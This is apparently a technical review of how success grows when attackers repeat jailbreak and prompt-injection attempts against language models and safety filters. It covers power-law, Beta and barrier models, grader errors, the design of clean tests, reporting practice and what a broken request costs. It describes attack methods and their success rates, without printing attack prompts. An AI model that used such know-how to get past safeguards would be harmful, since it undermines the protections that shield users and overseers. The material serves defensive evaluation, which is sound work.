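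The same card also reports results with a filter added. Anthropic's probes check the material an agent reads for hidden instructions before the agent acts on it. In coding tests with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 without extended thinking from 17.4% to 4.1%, or by about three quarters. The number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded fell from 38 to 26, or by less than a third. On Opus 5 with extended thinking, both measures fell by about two thirds.

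For another model, Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell slightly with the probes, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a hit rose from eight to 11. A difference of three scenarios could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the probes did harm. The Opus 4.5 card has a similar result for the older Sonnet 4.5 operating a computer with extended thinking. Safeguards reduced success on a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but success within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. At hit rates that high, 200 attempts are far more than an attacker needs, so removing a third of the hits makes little difference.

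Anthropic's best results came from a browser test that combined the probes with a second filter, which blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 scenarios on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and in 11 on Opus 5. With them, attackers succeeded in one scenario on Opus 4.8 and none on Opus 5. But attackers had only ten attempts per scenario, and if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all ten would fail about 90% of the time. Anthropic argues that the two filters fail independently because one checks incoming material and the other checks outgoing actions. This difference makes independence more plausible but doesn't establish it.

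Few developers publish enough results for such comparisons. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google and Meta gave no multi-attempt results. A single score can even mislead readers about which of two attacks is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing only the number and arrangement of attempts.

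Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that tests many companies' models in the same way. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 prompt injections, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says these were 15 different attacks, so the figures don't come from random variants of one text. The tracker also covers safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which are closer to the filters discussed here. iAfrica reports that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

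## What curve does success follow across many requests?

The single-request formula overstates how many requests in a set an attacker will break if it is applied to the set's average hit rate. Suppose one request has p = 10% and another has p = 0.01%. Their average p is about 5%, and the formula then gives a 99.4% chance of a hit within 100 attempts. But 100 attempts will almost always break the first request and will break the second only 1% of the time, so the average success rate is about 50%.

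| Attempts | Request with p = 10% | Request with p = 0.01% | Average of the two | Formula with the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1% | 50% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

When p varies between requests, using the average p always overstates the chance of success over more than one attempt. The chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, so its average over several requests is higher than its value at the average p.

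The easy request accounts for nearly all the curve's growth up to about 50 attempts, and the hard request accounts for all of it after that. In a larger set, the late part of the curve likewise depends on the number of very hard requests.

### Fitting and forecasting the curve

Hughes and colleagues found that one simple formula described their best-of-N results on most models:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

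Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. When ASR@N is close to 100%, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken (at 95% it is 0.051). The formula is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always divides the left-hand side by the same number, 10^b. A plot of the left-hand side against N is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

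Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 imply that b is about 0.28. Extending the curve through those two points gives 88% at 100,000 attempts and 95% at about three million attempts per request, far more than Hughes and colleagues tested. They found that b was similar for many models, while the starting level, a, varied a lot.

They then fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final success rate. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. It was 4.4 points for text, forecast to 10,000 attempts, and 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio, both forecast to 7,200. The forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones.

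This test may have been easier than a real forecast. If Hughes and colleagues shuffled the full record of attempts here, as they did for their other estimates, the first 1,000 attempts already contained some information about later ones.

Some models also departed from the straight line. GPT-4o's curve bent slightly downwards, so failures fell faster than a power law. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large N, as if some requests were unbreakable, but Hughes and colleagues attribute this to their grading. The attack stopped as soon as the automatic grader reported a success. If a person later rejected that success, the request counted as unbroken even though it had never received its remaining attempts.

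### Why the average follows a power law

For a single request, the chance of failure decays exponentially with N, which is eventually faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), including Hughes, asked how exponential curves could average to a power law. They re-examined the results on the 159 harmful requests and studied small language models making repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. The chance of failure on each request or problem fell exponentially, even where the average followed a power law.

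To see how this can happen, suppose half the requests have p = 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, with each group half as large and ten times as hard as the last. Ten attempts leave about 65% of the requests unbroken, 100 leave 33%, 1,000 leave 16%, and 10,000 leave 8%. Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks roughly one more group, which roughly halves the share left unbroken. This is a power law with b = 0.30, even though each request follows its own exponential curve.

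Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. Let f(p) be the density of hit rates across requests, so that the average chance of failure is

average failure = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

When N is large, only requests with very small p still contribute, and for those (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Suppose that near zero the density has the form f(p) = C × p^(b−1). Substituting u = Np gives

average failure ≈ C × N^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

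The integral equals Γ(b), which does not depend on N, so failure falls as N^(−b). A rougher argument gives the same exponent. After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of requests below any small p is proportional to p^b, the share still unbroken is proportional to N^(−b).

The converse of the theorem also holds under mild technical conditions, so average failure can follow a power law only if the density of hit rates has this form near zero. The lowest hit rates therefore determine the shape of the curve at large N. If every request's hit rate is above some positive minimum, average failure eventually falls exponentially. If some requests have a hit rate of zero, the curve levels off instead.

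Short experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a fifth of the requests have p = 0 and an attacker quickly breaks the rest. After 100 attempts on each request, 20% of requests remain unbroken. If the hard fifth had p = 0.01% instead, 19.8% would remain unbroken. After 10,000 attempts on each request, the figures would be 20% and 7.4%.

Llama 3 8B's failures fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed this to the lack of a tail of very hard requests, since the attack broke every request within the budget. But that explanation depends on how the responses were graded. After checking by hand, Hughes and colleagues reported a 94% success rate for a Llama model of this size, and a few unbroken requests would be enough to form a tail.

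It is less clear why so many sets of requests have the right kind of tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build test sets deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data that produce a neat law. If so, b depends on the test set as well as the model, and the same model could therefore have a different b on requests that real attackers care about.

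The tail can also be used to forecast the curve. A test with 1,000 attempts per request can't measure a hit rate far below 0.1%, but it shows how many requests had no hits. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution of hit rates that matched this count, then calculated the curve from that distribution. On artificial data with a known b, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the curve. On real data the two methods roughly agreed, though less closely for harmful requests than for maths problems.

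### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues built a similar forecasting method, called SABER, around one particular distribution. They assume that hit rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The constant α controls how many requests have hit rates close to zero, and β controls how quickly high hit rates become rare. This distribution makes the average failure easy to calculate, because multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes β to β + N. Comparing the area under the curve before and after gives

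average failure = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

For large N this is close to [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α). Failure therefore follows a power law, with α in the role of b. (In a passage on how many attempts an attacker needs, Feng and colleagues write that a small α means fast growth in risk. Their formula implies the reverse.)

Feng and colleagues simulated their method with α = 0.4 and β = 4. With those values, the average probability that all N attempts fail is about 1.69 × N^(−0.4), so the average success rate is about 73% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. The average hit rate on a single attempt is α/(α+β), or 9.1%. If every request had that hit rate, 100 attempts would break 99.99% of them.

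In the same model, after i failures on a request of unknown difficulty, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α+β+i). With these values, it is 9.1% at the start, 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The request hasn't changed, but a long run of failures is evidence that it was hard from the beginning. When p is known, past failures add no information about its difficulty.

For the same reason, the average number of attempts per request can be useless. In this example, half the requests succeed within 18 attempts, but the average number of attempts up to the first success is infinite. The average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, because the very hard requests take so many attempts that they dominate it.

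To make a forecast, Feng and colleagues make 100 attempts at each request, estimate α from the number of hits, and scale down the failures they observed:

1 − ASR@1000 ≈ (1 − ASR@100) × (100/1000)^α

They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic graders. For comparison, they put each request's observed hit rate into the single-request formula and averaged the results. That simpler method treats every request with no hits in 100 attempts as unbreakable, so its forecasts are too low.

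The Beta method had much smaller errors than the simpler one in all of the paper's comparisons below. The paper's abstract gives a mean error of 1.66 percentage points for the Beta method and 12.04 for the simpler one. The introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the twelve individual results average 1.66, so the abstract is right. Another comparison in the paper gives errors of 1.8 and 9.4 points for the same forecast.

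The Beta forecast had larger errors for the attack most relevant here, the random text changes that Hughes and colleagues used. It was off by 2.8 points on average and by 6 at worst. The choice of grader mattered more than the forecasting error. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack's success rate at 1,000 attempts was 98% according to one grader and 88% according to the other.

Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also too low, at least for the models they broke most often. Both patterns suggest that failures fall somewhat faster at large N than a power law fitted to the early attempts predicts.

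Grading mistakes could produce the same pattern, because false successes would add up over 1,000 attempts and matter most for the requests that are actually hardest.

### Why the weaker attack can take the lead

Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that defeats other models' refusals. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often on a single attempt, but within 15 attempts random changes had overtaken it. After 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

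An attack with a higher average success rate on one attempt can fall behind over many attempts if its successes are concentrated on fewer requests. Suppose one attack has p = 40% on half the requests and zero on the rest, while another has p = 5% on all of them. On one attempt, their success rates are 20% and 5%. After 15 attempts per request, the first attack has reached about 50%, its maximum, while the second has reached 54% and is still rising.

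The same reversal can happen between two defences. LlamaGuard-3, as described earlier, let through far more attempts than SAGE, but on slightly fewer requests.

### When failures start to fall exponentially

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) reported in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that the curve can change from a power law to something faster. They used two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, to produce text that makes a model more likely to comply, and added it to harmful requests. They sampled the model's replies many times and used another language model to grade them. Failures fell as a power of N without the added text. Adding it made failures fall exponentially on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B, but they stayed close to a power law on a stronger model that the researchers call GPT-Turbo-4.5.

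Their formula for the share of requests still unbroken combines the two kinds of decay:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The constant ν plays the same role as b and α. The constant μ depends on p_min, the lowest hit rate that any request can have, through the equation e^(−μ) = 1 − p_min. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, p_min and μ are both zero and only the power law remains. Otherwise, even the safest request has some chance of an unsafe answer, and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

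The exponential factor takes over at roughly N = 1/p_min. In Halder and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B under GCG, the highest probability of a safe answer was about 90%, which makes p_min about 10%. The exponential factor by itself cuts failures to 0.5% after 50 attempts. If p_min were 0.01%, it would take over at around 10,000 attempts, and a shorter experiment would show only the power law.

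They also proposed a mechanism based on spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions, so the material can settle into many arrangements. In the model, each arrangement represents a possible reply, and some clusters of arrangements are unsafe. The added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls replies towards the unsafe clusters. A weak field leaves some requests almost perfectly safe and produces a power law, whereas a strong field gives every request some chance of an unsafe reply and produces exponential decay.

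In their summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Halder and colleagues describe this as a simplified model in which a reply has only two kinds of token. The model shows that one mechanism could produce both curves. The evidence that real language models behave this way is weaker, because it consists of similarly shaped curves from models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

### Biroli's barriers

In September 2026 Marco Biroli of the University of Chicago disputed both the power law and the exponential change. In *Escaping Alignment*, he describes each attempt as a jump over a barrier. A barrier of height E gives a hit rate of p = e^(−E), so a hit rate of 1% corresponds to a height of 4.6 and 0.01% to 9.2.

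The barrier has two parts. One belongs to the request and stays the same however the attacker alters the text. The other changes from variant to variant, and sampling at a higher temperature makes it easier to cross:

p for one variant = e^(−(request barrier + variant barrier / temperature))

Biroli assumes the request barriers follow a bell curve across requests. The variant barriers follow an exponential distribution, so low barriers are common and high ones are rare, and their typical height depends on the request. Five numbers describe a model completely: an average and a spread for each of the two parts, and the correlation between them.

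Averaging over variants gives each request a single effective barrier. These barriers also roughly follow a bell curve across requests, which makes the hit rates log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). A log-normal distribution has fewer hit rates very close to zero than a Beta distribution does. By Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, this shortage rules out a true power law.

Instead, the exponent increases with N. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with barriers above log N. Each tenfold increase in N raises that cut-off by 2.3, and further out in the tail of a bell curve, each step of that size removes a larger fraction of the remaining requests.

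For the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's fit gives an average effective barrier of 4.40 with a standard deviation of 1.76. A bell curve with those values implies that about 77% of requests remain unbroken after ten attempts, 37% after 100, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. Successive tenfold increases in attempts therefore divide the unbroken share by about 2, 5 and 17. A power law drawn through the first two points would understate the attacker's success, because it would predict that 18% of requests remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts and 8% after 10,000.

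In Biroli's measurements, the local exponent (the slope of the curve at a given number of attempts) rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and showed no sign of settling at a fixed value.

The spread of the barriers matters as well as their average height. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct have similar average barriers, 2.75 and 3.07, but standard deviations of 1.89 and 0.55. Bell curves with these values imply that ten attempts leave about 49% of requests unbroken on the Llama model and 61% on the Qwen model. After 100 attempts the order is reversed, with about 14% unbroken on Llama and 3% on Qwen. (These figures compare the shapes of the curves rather than the safety of the models, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack for each one.)

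Biroli concludes that a wide spread in difficulty across requests helps a defender against very large N, but leaves some requests easy to get through. Whether a developer should want that depends on which requests are easy. An average over requests weights them equally, but a developer would gladly accept weaker protection on some minor requests if the most dangerous ones had the highest barriers.

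Safety training seems to widen the spread of barriers across requests, which would be a further reason, besides the design of test sets, why some requests are so much harder than others. The version of Qwen2.5-7B without safety training had an average barrier of 0.72, or a hit rate of about 50%, and a standard deviation of 0.32. The trained version's barriers were much higher and more than five times as spread out.

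### Testing the two forecasts

To compare his model with the Beta model, Biroli fitted both to the results from the first 100 variants of each of 400 harmful requests. He then ran a separate attack with 10,000 variants per request. Both models forecast the share of requests still unbroken, and he measured their errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

| Model | Biroli's model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
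| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.09 | 0.29 |

An error of 0.09 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and errors of 0.22 and 0.29 correspond to factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. With one reply per variant, only the average and spread of the effective barriers affect the curve, so Biroli's advantage doesn't simply come from having five adjustable numbers instead of two.

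These errors can't be compared with the percentage points that Feng and colleagues reported. If 0.4% of requests are unbroken, a forecast of 0.8% is wrong by a factor of two, but the predicted success rate is wrong by only 0.4 percentage points (99.2% instead of 99.6%). A developer who wants to know roughly how many requests will be broken could use either model. The difference between the models matters more to someone asking how long the last few requests will remain unbroken.

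On the 3B model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 variants. They diverged only once fewer than 0.1% of requests were expected to remain unbroken, which is less than one request in a set of 400. The comparison at that point depends on the hit rates of a few of the hardest requests. The 7B model is better evidence for Biroli because the forecasts diverged within a few hundred variants, when more requests were still unbroken.

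Biroli's model kept its advantage when the answers were graded differently. A human audit had found that the main automatic grader labelled far too many answers harmful, so he repeated the test twice, once with a stricter grader and once counting only answers that both graders flagged. Across the three sets of results, errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 for his model, 0.10 to 0.29 for the Beta model, and 0.15 to 1.30 for a simple power law. With the stricter grader, he also fitted the models to half the requests and predicted the results for the other half. Errors were 0.02 to 0.07 for his model and 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta model.

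Biroli also fitted the model at temperature 1 and got useful predictions of hit rates at four other temperatures. The errors were about four to seven times smaller when temperature affected only the variant barrier than when it affected the request barrier too.

These results cover a narrow range of systems. Biroli fitted five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and ran the long forecasting test on only two of them, both from the Qwen family. All the requests were in English, and most of the results came from a single set of requests. In most runs he added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do. A separate test that altered characters in the text instead gave results of the same general form.

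### Is the exponential change real?

Biroli thinks that the change Halder and colleagues reported may come from using a limited number of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once attackers have broken almost everything else, that request accounts for nearly all the remaining failure, and its own failure falls exponentially. For a set of P requests whose hardest has hit rate p_min, the curve at large N becomes

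average failure ≈ (1 − p_min)^N / P

The exponential part therefore appears even if some requests in the wider population are arbitrarily hard. Adding more requests to the experiment can test whether it comes from the limited set or from a minimum hit rate shared by every possible request. If there is such a minimum, the exponential part should start at about the same N however many requests are included. If it comes from the limited set, it will usually start later as the set grows, because a larger set will usually contain a harder request.

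Biroli ran this check by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. The change came later in larger subsets, as his explanation predicts. The timing also depended heavily on the grader. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the exponential part began after about 100 attempts with the lenient grader. With the stricter grader, it hadn't begun by 10,000 attempts, and the estimate from the fitted model was about 20,000.

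That is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it doesn't show what happened in the other experiments. Halder and colleagues found the exponential change when they added text from GCG and AutoDAN, and Biroli excludes attacks of that kind from his model. An effective attack could raise the hit rate of every possible request above some minimum, in which case the change would be real. Or it could raise the hit rate of only the hardest request in the set, which would make a finite-set effect appear much earlier. Under both explanations, added text makes failures fall faster on the same requests. Repeating Halder and colleagues' attacks on sets of different sizes would help tell them apart.

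None of these curves comes from a model with a separate safety filter in front of it, and the Beta model was a poor fit for Zhang and colleagues' runs against filters. Forecasts based on refusals could therefore be wrong for a filtered system. A power law predicts too few successes if the exponent rises with N, as Biroli found, and too many if the filter reliably stops every variant of some requests.

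## How can a filter's resistance to many attempts be measured?

To measure how well a filtered system resists many attempts, a developer has to test the system itself rather than rely on forecasts based on refusals. The results are harder to interpret when the filter is good, because the test may produce no successful attacks.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts at one request and gets no hits. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

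(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 attempts with no successes, the upper bound on p is about 0.3%. If p were that high, the chance of an attacker failing 10,000 times in a row would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. An attacker with only 100 attempts would have a 26% chance of at least one success. The true p may be far lower, or zero, but the test hasn't ruled out 0.3%.

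The same equation gives the size of test a developer needs. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with N attempts has at most a chance r of success, the developer needs this many clean attempts:

n = N × log(0.05) / log(1 − r)

For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, that means:

| Highest acceptable chance of success | Clean attempts needed at one request |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 43,000 |
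| 10% | 284,000 |
| 1% | 3.0 million |

A clean test with as many attempts as the attacker can make therefore rules out very little.

Combining many requests makes the bound look better than it is. If 100 requests each survive 1,000 attempts, the bound on their average p is 0.003%. But the average would also be 0.003% if 99 of the requests had p = 0 and the other had p = 0.3%. An attacker who wanted an answer to that one request would almost certainly get it within 10,000 attempts.

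The bound also assumes that attempts are independent. In the earlier example, the 1,000 variants formed 20 groups, and all the variants in a group received the same verdict. That test amounts to only 20 independent attempts, so the bound is 14% rather than 0.3%.

Results from other requests can improve the estimate for a request with no hits. In the earlier Beta example, a request with no hits in 1,000 attempts has an expected hit rate of 0.04%, but the attacker still has a 62% chance of a hit in the next 10,000 attempts. Both figures depend on the assumed distribution.

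Leaving out the requests with no hits biases the result in the other direction. *Escaping Alignment* includes them as upper limits on p. When Biroli fitted each request separately and dropped those with too few hits, Llama-3.1-8B's average barrier fell from 2.75 to 2.05. This raised the typical hit rate from 6% to 13%, because the hardest requests were missing.

A developer can save compute in a large test by running an input filter without the model. Every hit has to get past the filter, so p can't exceed the filter's miss rate. If the filter blocks all of 300,000 independent variants of a request, the upper bound on p is 0.001%. This test also needs no grader, since every variant is harmful by design. If the filter misses some variants, the tester needs the model's answers to find out which of those were hits. Testing an output filter always requires the model's answers.

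### How grader errors accumulate

Suppose a grader wrongly labels a share g of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it reports at least one false success in N harmless answers is

1 − (1 − g)^N

If g, the grader's false-positive rate per answer, is 0.1%, the grader will report at least one false success for 63% of requests after 1,000 answers each, and for practically all of them after 10,000. A completely safe system would appear to fail more often as attempts increased, as a vulnerable one would under a slow best-of-N attack.

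Checking the grader beforehand is unlikely to solve this. To keep false successes below 5% of requests when each request gets 10,000 answers, g would have to be below about one in 195,000. By the bound above, showing this would require the grader to label about 584,000 harmless answers without a mistake.

A filter can make false successes less likely, as long as the tester counts blocked attempts as failures without sending them to the grader. If the filter blocks 99% of 1,000 attempts, the grader scores only about ten answers, and the chance of a false success falls from 63% to about 1%.

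Some grader errors are random. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that a grader running above temperature 0 can give the same answer different verdicts, and proposes counting a success only if several verdicts are all "harmful". If each verdict had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, requiring two would cut the chance of at least one false success over 1,000 answers from 63% to 0.1%. Repetition doesn't help when a grader misreads an answer the same way every time, and using several graders may not help either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with human labels and found that the graders were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong.

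Graders also give different results because they apply different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without altering the text. Keyword matching, which accepts any answer that lacks a standard refusal phrase, even an incoherent one, counted all 50 requests as successes. A trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. With only one attempt per request, all three automatic methods gave 0%, so the apparent effect of repetition ranged from 50 to 100 percentage points depending on the grader.

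### Checking the answers by hand

Hughes and colleagues reviewed every answer that their automatic grader had flagged as a possible success. They had noticed that false successes often restated the request, were too short to be useful, or showed the model trying to decode the scrambled text instead of following it. To stop the attack from ending early on such answers, they required a success to have more than 50 words, differ from the request by more than eight words, and contain no phrases typical of decoding.

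Some false successes still got through, and reclassifying them by hand produced the apparent plateau described earlier. Hughes and colleagues suggest resuming the attack from where it stopped. Reviewing only flagged answers also misses harmful answers that the grader marked as harmless.

Biroli's audit covered both kinds of error. The two graders were the lenient Granite Guardian and a stricter classifier from the makers of HarmBench. Biroli hand-labelled 500 answers from his long run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without seeing the graders' verdicts. He counted an answer as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a degraded form, and excluded 37 answers he was unsure about.

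| Graders that flagged the answer | Answers in the run | Harmful in the checked sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Granite only, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Granite only, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| HarmBench only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

When the samples were weighted by group size, Biroli agreed with 14% of Granite's harm labels and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. The choice of grader also changed which requests appeared unbreakable. After 10,000 attempts each, every request had at least 90 successes according to Granite, but five had none according to the HarmBench classifier, and 39 had none when both graders had to agree.

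Scaled up to the whole run, the samples in the table imply about 29,000 harmful answers among those that at least one grader flagged and about 119,000 among those that neither flagged. The second estimate is based on only three harmful answers, and Biroli's 95% interval for the harmful share of unflagged answers is 1% to 9%. But even 1% would mean about 38,000 missed harmful answers.

By these estimates, about 3.7% of all answers were harmful. Granite flagged a similar share, 4.4%, but most of the answers it flagged were harmless. A grader's overall rate can therefore be roughly right because the harmless answers it flags offset the harmful ones it misses.

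A test with no reported hits is also weaker evidence of resistance if the grader misses hits. If a grader recognises only 30% of hits, 1,000 attempts with no reported hits give an upper bound on p of about 1%, compared with 0.3% if it recognised them all. The HarmBench classifier caught 30% of the harmful answers that at least one of the two graders had flagged, and it probably caught a smaller share of all harmful answers.

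### Correcting a success rate for false successes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides a larger check, with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. An automatic grader had flagged all the answers as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper gives these counts but swaps the percentages.) Four other graders performed only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of the answers. This selection included only answers that the first grader had flagged, so the result doesn't mean that graders are this poor on ordinary refusals, most of which are easy to recognise.

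The paper corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

That correction can be too severe when a request has several flagged answers, since only one of them has to be harmful. If each flag independently has a 14% chance of being right, the chance of a real success is 14% with one flagged answer and 95% with 20. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the chance that at least one flagged answer is actually harmful. After this correction, repeated sampling was still much more effective than a single attempt. False successes often affected it less, because most of the successful runs contained several harmful answers.

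This more generous correction could fail on the hardest requests. In Biroli's audit, only about 2% of the answers that Granite alone had flagged on the 20 hardest requests were harmful. At that rate, twenty flagged answers would have a 33% chance of including at least one harmful answer, compared with the 95% calculated from the average. The hardest requests determine the success rate at large N, so a tester should check flagged answers to those requests separately. That check is more informative if the tester collects several flagged answers per request, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends, instead of stopping at the first.

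### More attempts or more requests

Suppose a tester can make 100,000 attempts, and one request in 100 is weak, with p = 5%, while the rest have p = 0. If the tester picks 100 requests at random and tries each 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that none of them is weak. With 1,000 requests and 100 attempts each, the tester will almost certainly include several weak requests and get hits on them. For a fixed total of independent attempts, spreading them over more requests, chosen at random, never reduces the chance of at least one hit.

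In the Opus 5 test described earlier, leaving out the one weak task would have made the result look perfect.

But a test with few attempts per request can't show how well the filter would withstand a long attack with the hardest requests. A request with no hits in 100 attempts could still have a p of 3%. A sensible compromise is to make a few attempts on each of many requests, then many more on the most dangerous ones, including some that had no hits.

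A forecast of the average success rate needs less data. Feng and colleagues found that raising the number of attempts per request from 50 to 200 cut their average error for ASR@1000 from 2.3 to 1.3 percentage points. In another comparison, the error rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Errors were also higher when some requests received many more attempts than others.

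### Why results don't carry over

A measured hit rate applies only to the attack, target and grader used to measure it. Feng and colleagues say the same of the constants in their model, and add that these may also change with the set of requests. In one example from Biroli's results, switching from noise inside the model to spelling changes lowered the typical hit rate on the same 100 requests from about 5% to 1.4%.

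The choice of requests made a larger difference. When the HarmBench classifier graded the results, 86 of 200 requests from the HarmBench collection had no successes after 1,950 attempts each. With the same model, noise level and grader, only five of 400 requests from another collection, AdvBench, had none, although those requests received five times as many attempts.

For a filtered system, the target includes the filter's version and threshold, so retraining the filter or moving the threshold calls for a new test. A clean best-of-N test does not put an upper bound on the success of guided search, because p can rise during the search. If the search uses the grader's verdicts, it may start producing answers that fool the grader. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend a different grader for the final evaluation where possible.

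### What a report should state

Nguyen and colleagues give recommendations for reporting attacks on models, and most of them also apply to filters. Combined with the calculations above, they suggest that a report should state:

- the number of attempts per request, when the attack stopped, and whether the success rate counts answers or requests
- the number of requests, how the tester chose them, and how many had no hits
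- the definition of success, the grader, and its error rates in both directions on hand-checked answers from the same test
- the filter's version and threshold, its false-positive rate at that threshold, and the model and temperature used with it
- whether attempts were independent or guided, and how many different texts the attacker sent
- the success rate from repeating the unaltered requests the same number of times
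- how much the results varied between complete runs

Nguyen and colleagues also favour recording individual attempts. With a record of every verdict, a reader could calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts and see whether the successes were spread evenly across requests or came from a few weak ones.

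## What does a usable success cost the attacker?

If each attempt costs c and has probability p of producing a hit, the first hit takes 1/p attempts on average and costs c/p. At one cent per attempt and a hit rate of 0.1%, that is 1,000 attempts, or $10.

The attacker then has to find the hit among the failures. A blocked attempt costs nothing to check, because the interface reports the block, but a person or a program has to read every answer that comes back. If a share a of attempts returns an answer, and checking one answer costs k, then

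expected cost of a hit = (c + a × k) / p

Suppose the filter blocks 95% of the 1,000 attempts, which leaves 50 answers for the attacker to check. An automatic grader that costs one cent per answer adds 50 cents to the bill, while paying a person one dollar per answer adds $50, five times the cost of the attempts.

Automatic graders make mistakes, and hits are rare, so most of the answers they flag may be false alarms. If all 1,000 attempts return an answer and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the failures, the attacker gets about ten false alarms for every hit. An expert could sort through the eleven answers. An attacker who can't tell a real answer from a useless one has to guess, and would pick the hit one time in eleven. A grader can also overlook hits. One that recognises only half of them doubles the whole bill, because the attacker keeps paying for attempts after each hit it misses. (The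 formula leaves out the cost of replacing accounts, which matters if the provider bans users after repeated rejections.)

### What the $9 attack covered

Hughes and colleagues report in their appendix that best-of-N with 100 attempts broke 49.4% of requests on GPT-4o for $8.66, including both the model's answers and the GPT-4o grader. The price almost certainly covers all 159 requests, as the success rate does. That works out at about 11 cents for each of the 79 requests broken.

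Those 100 attempts probably cost more than the appendix reports. Its figures rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of attempts, from $8.66 at 100 to $866 at 10,000. Real costs would rise more slowly, because the attack stops spending money on a request once it succeeds. Hughes and colleagues seem to have spread the cost of the full run evenly over its 10,000 rounds, which understates the cost of the early rounds, when most requests were still unbroken. Going by the success rates in the same table, the first 100 rounds on GPT-4o would have cost roughly $30, or 38 cents per broken request. The remaining 9,900 rounds broke only 62 more requests for about $836, or about $13 each.

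The totals for the full run don't depend on how the cost was spread:

| Model | Cost of up to 10,000 attempts per request | Requests broken, of 159 | Cost per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $321 | 151 | $2 |
| GPT-4o | $866 | 141 | $6 |
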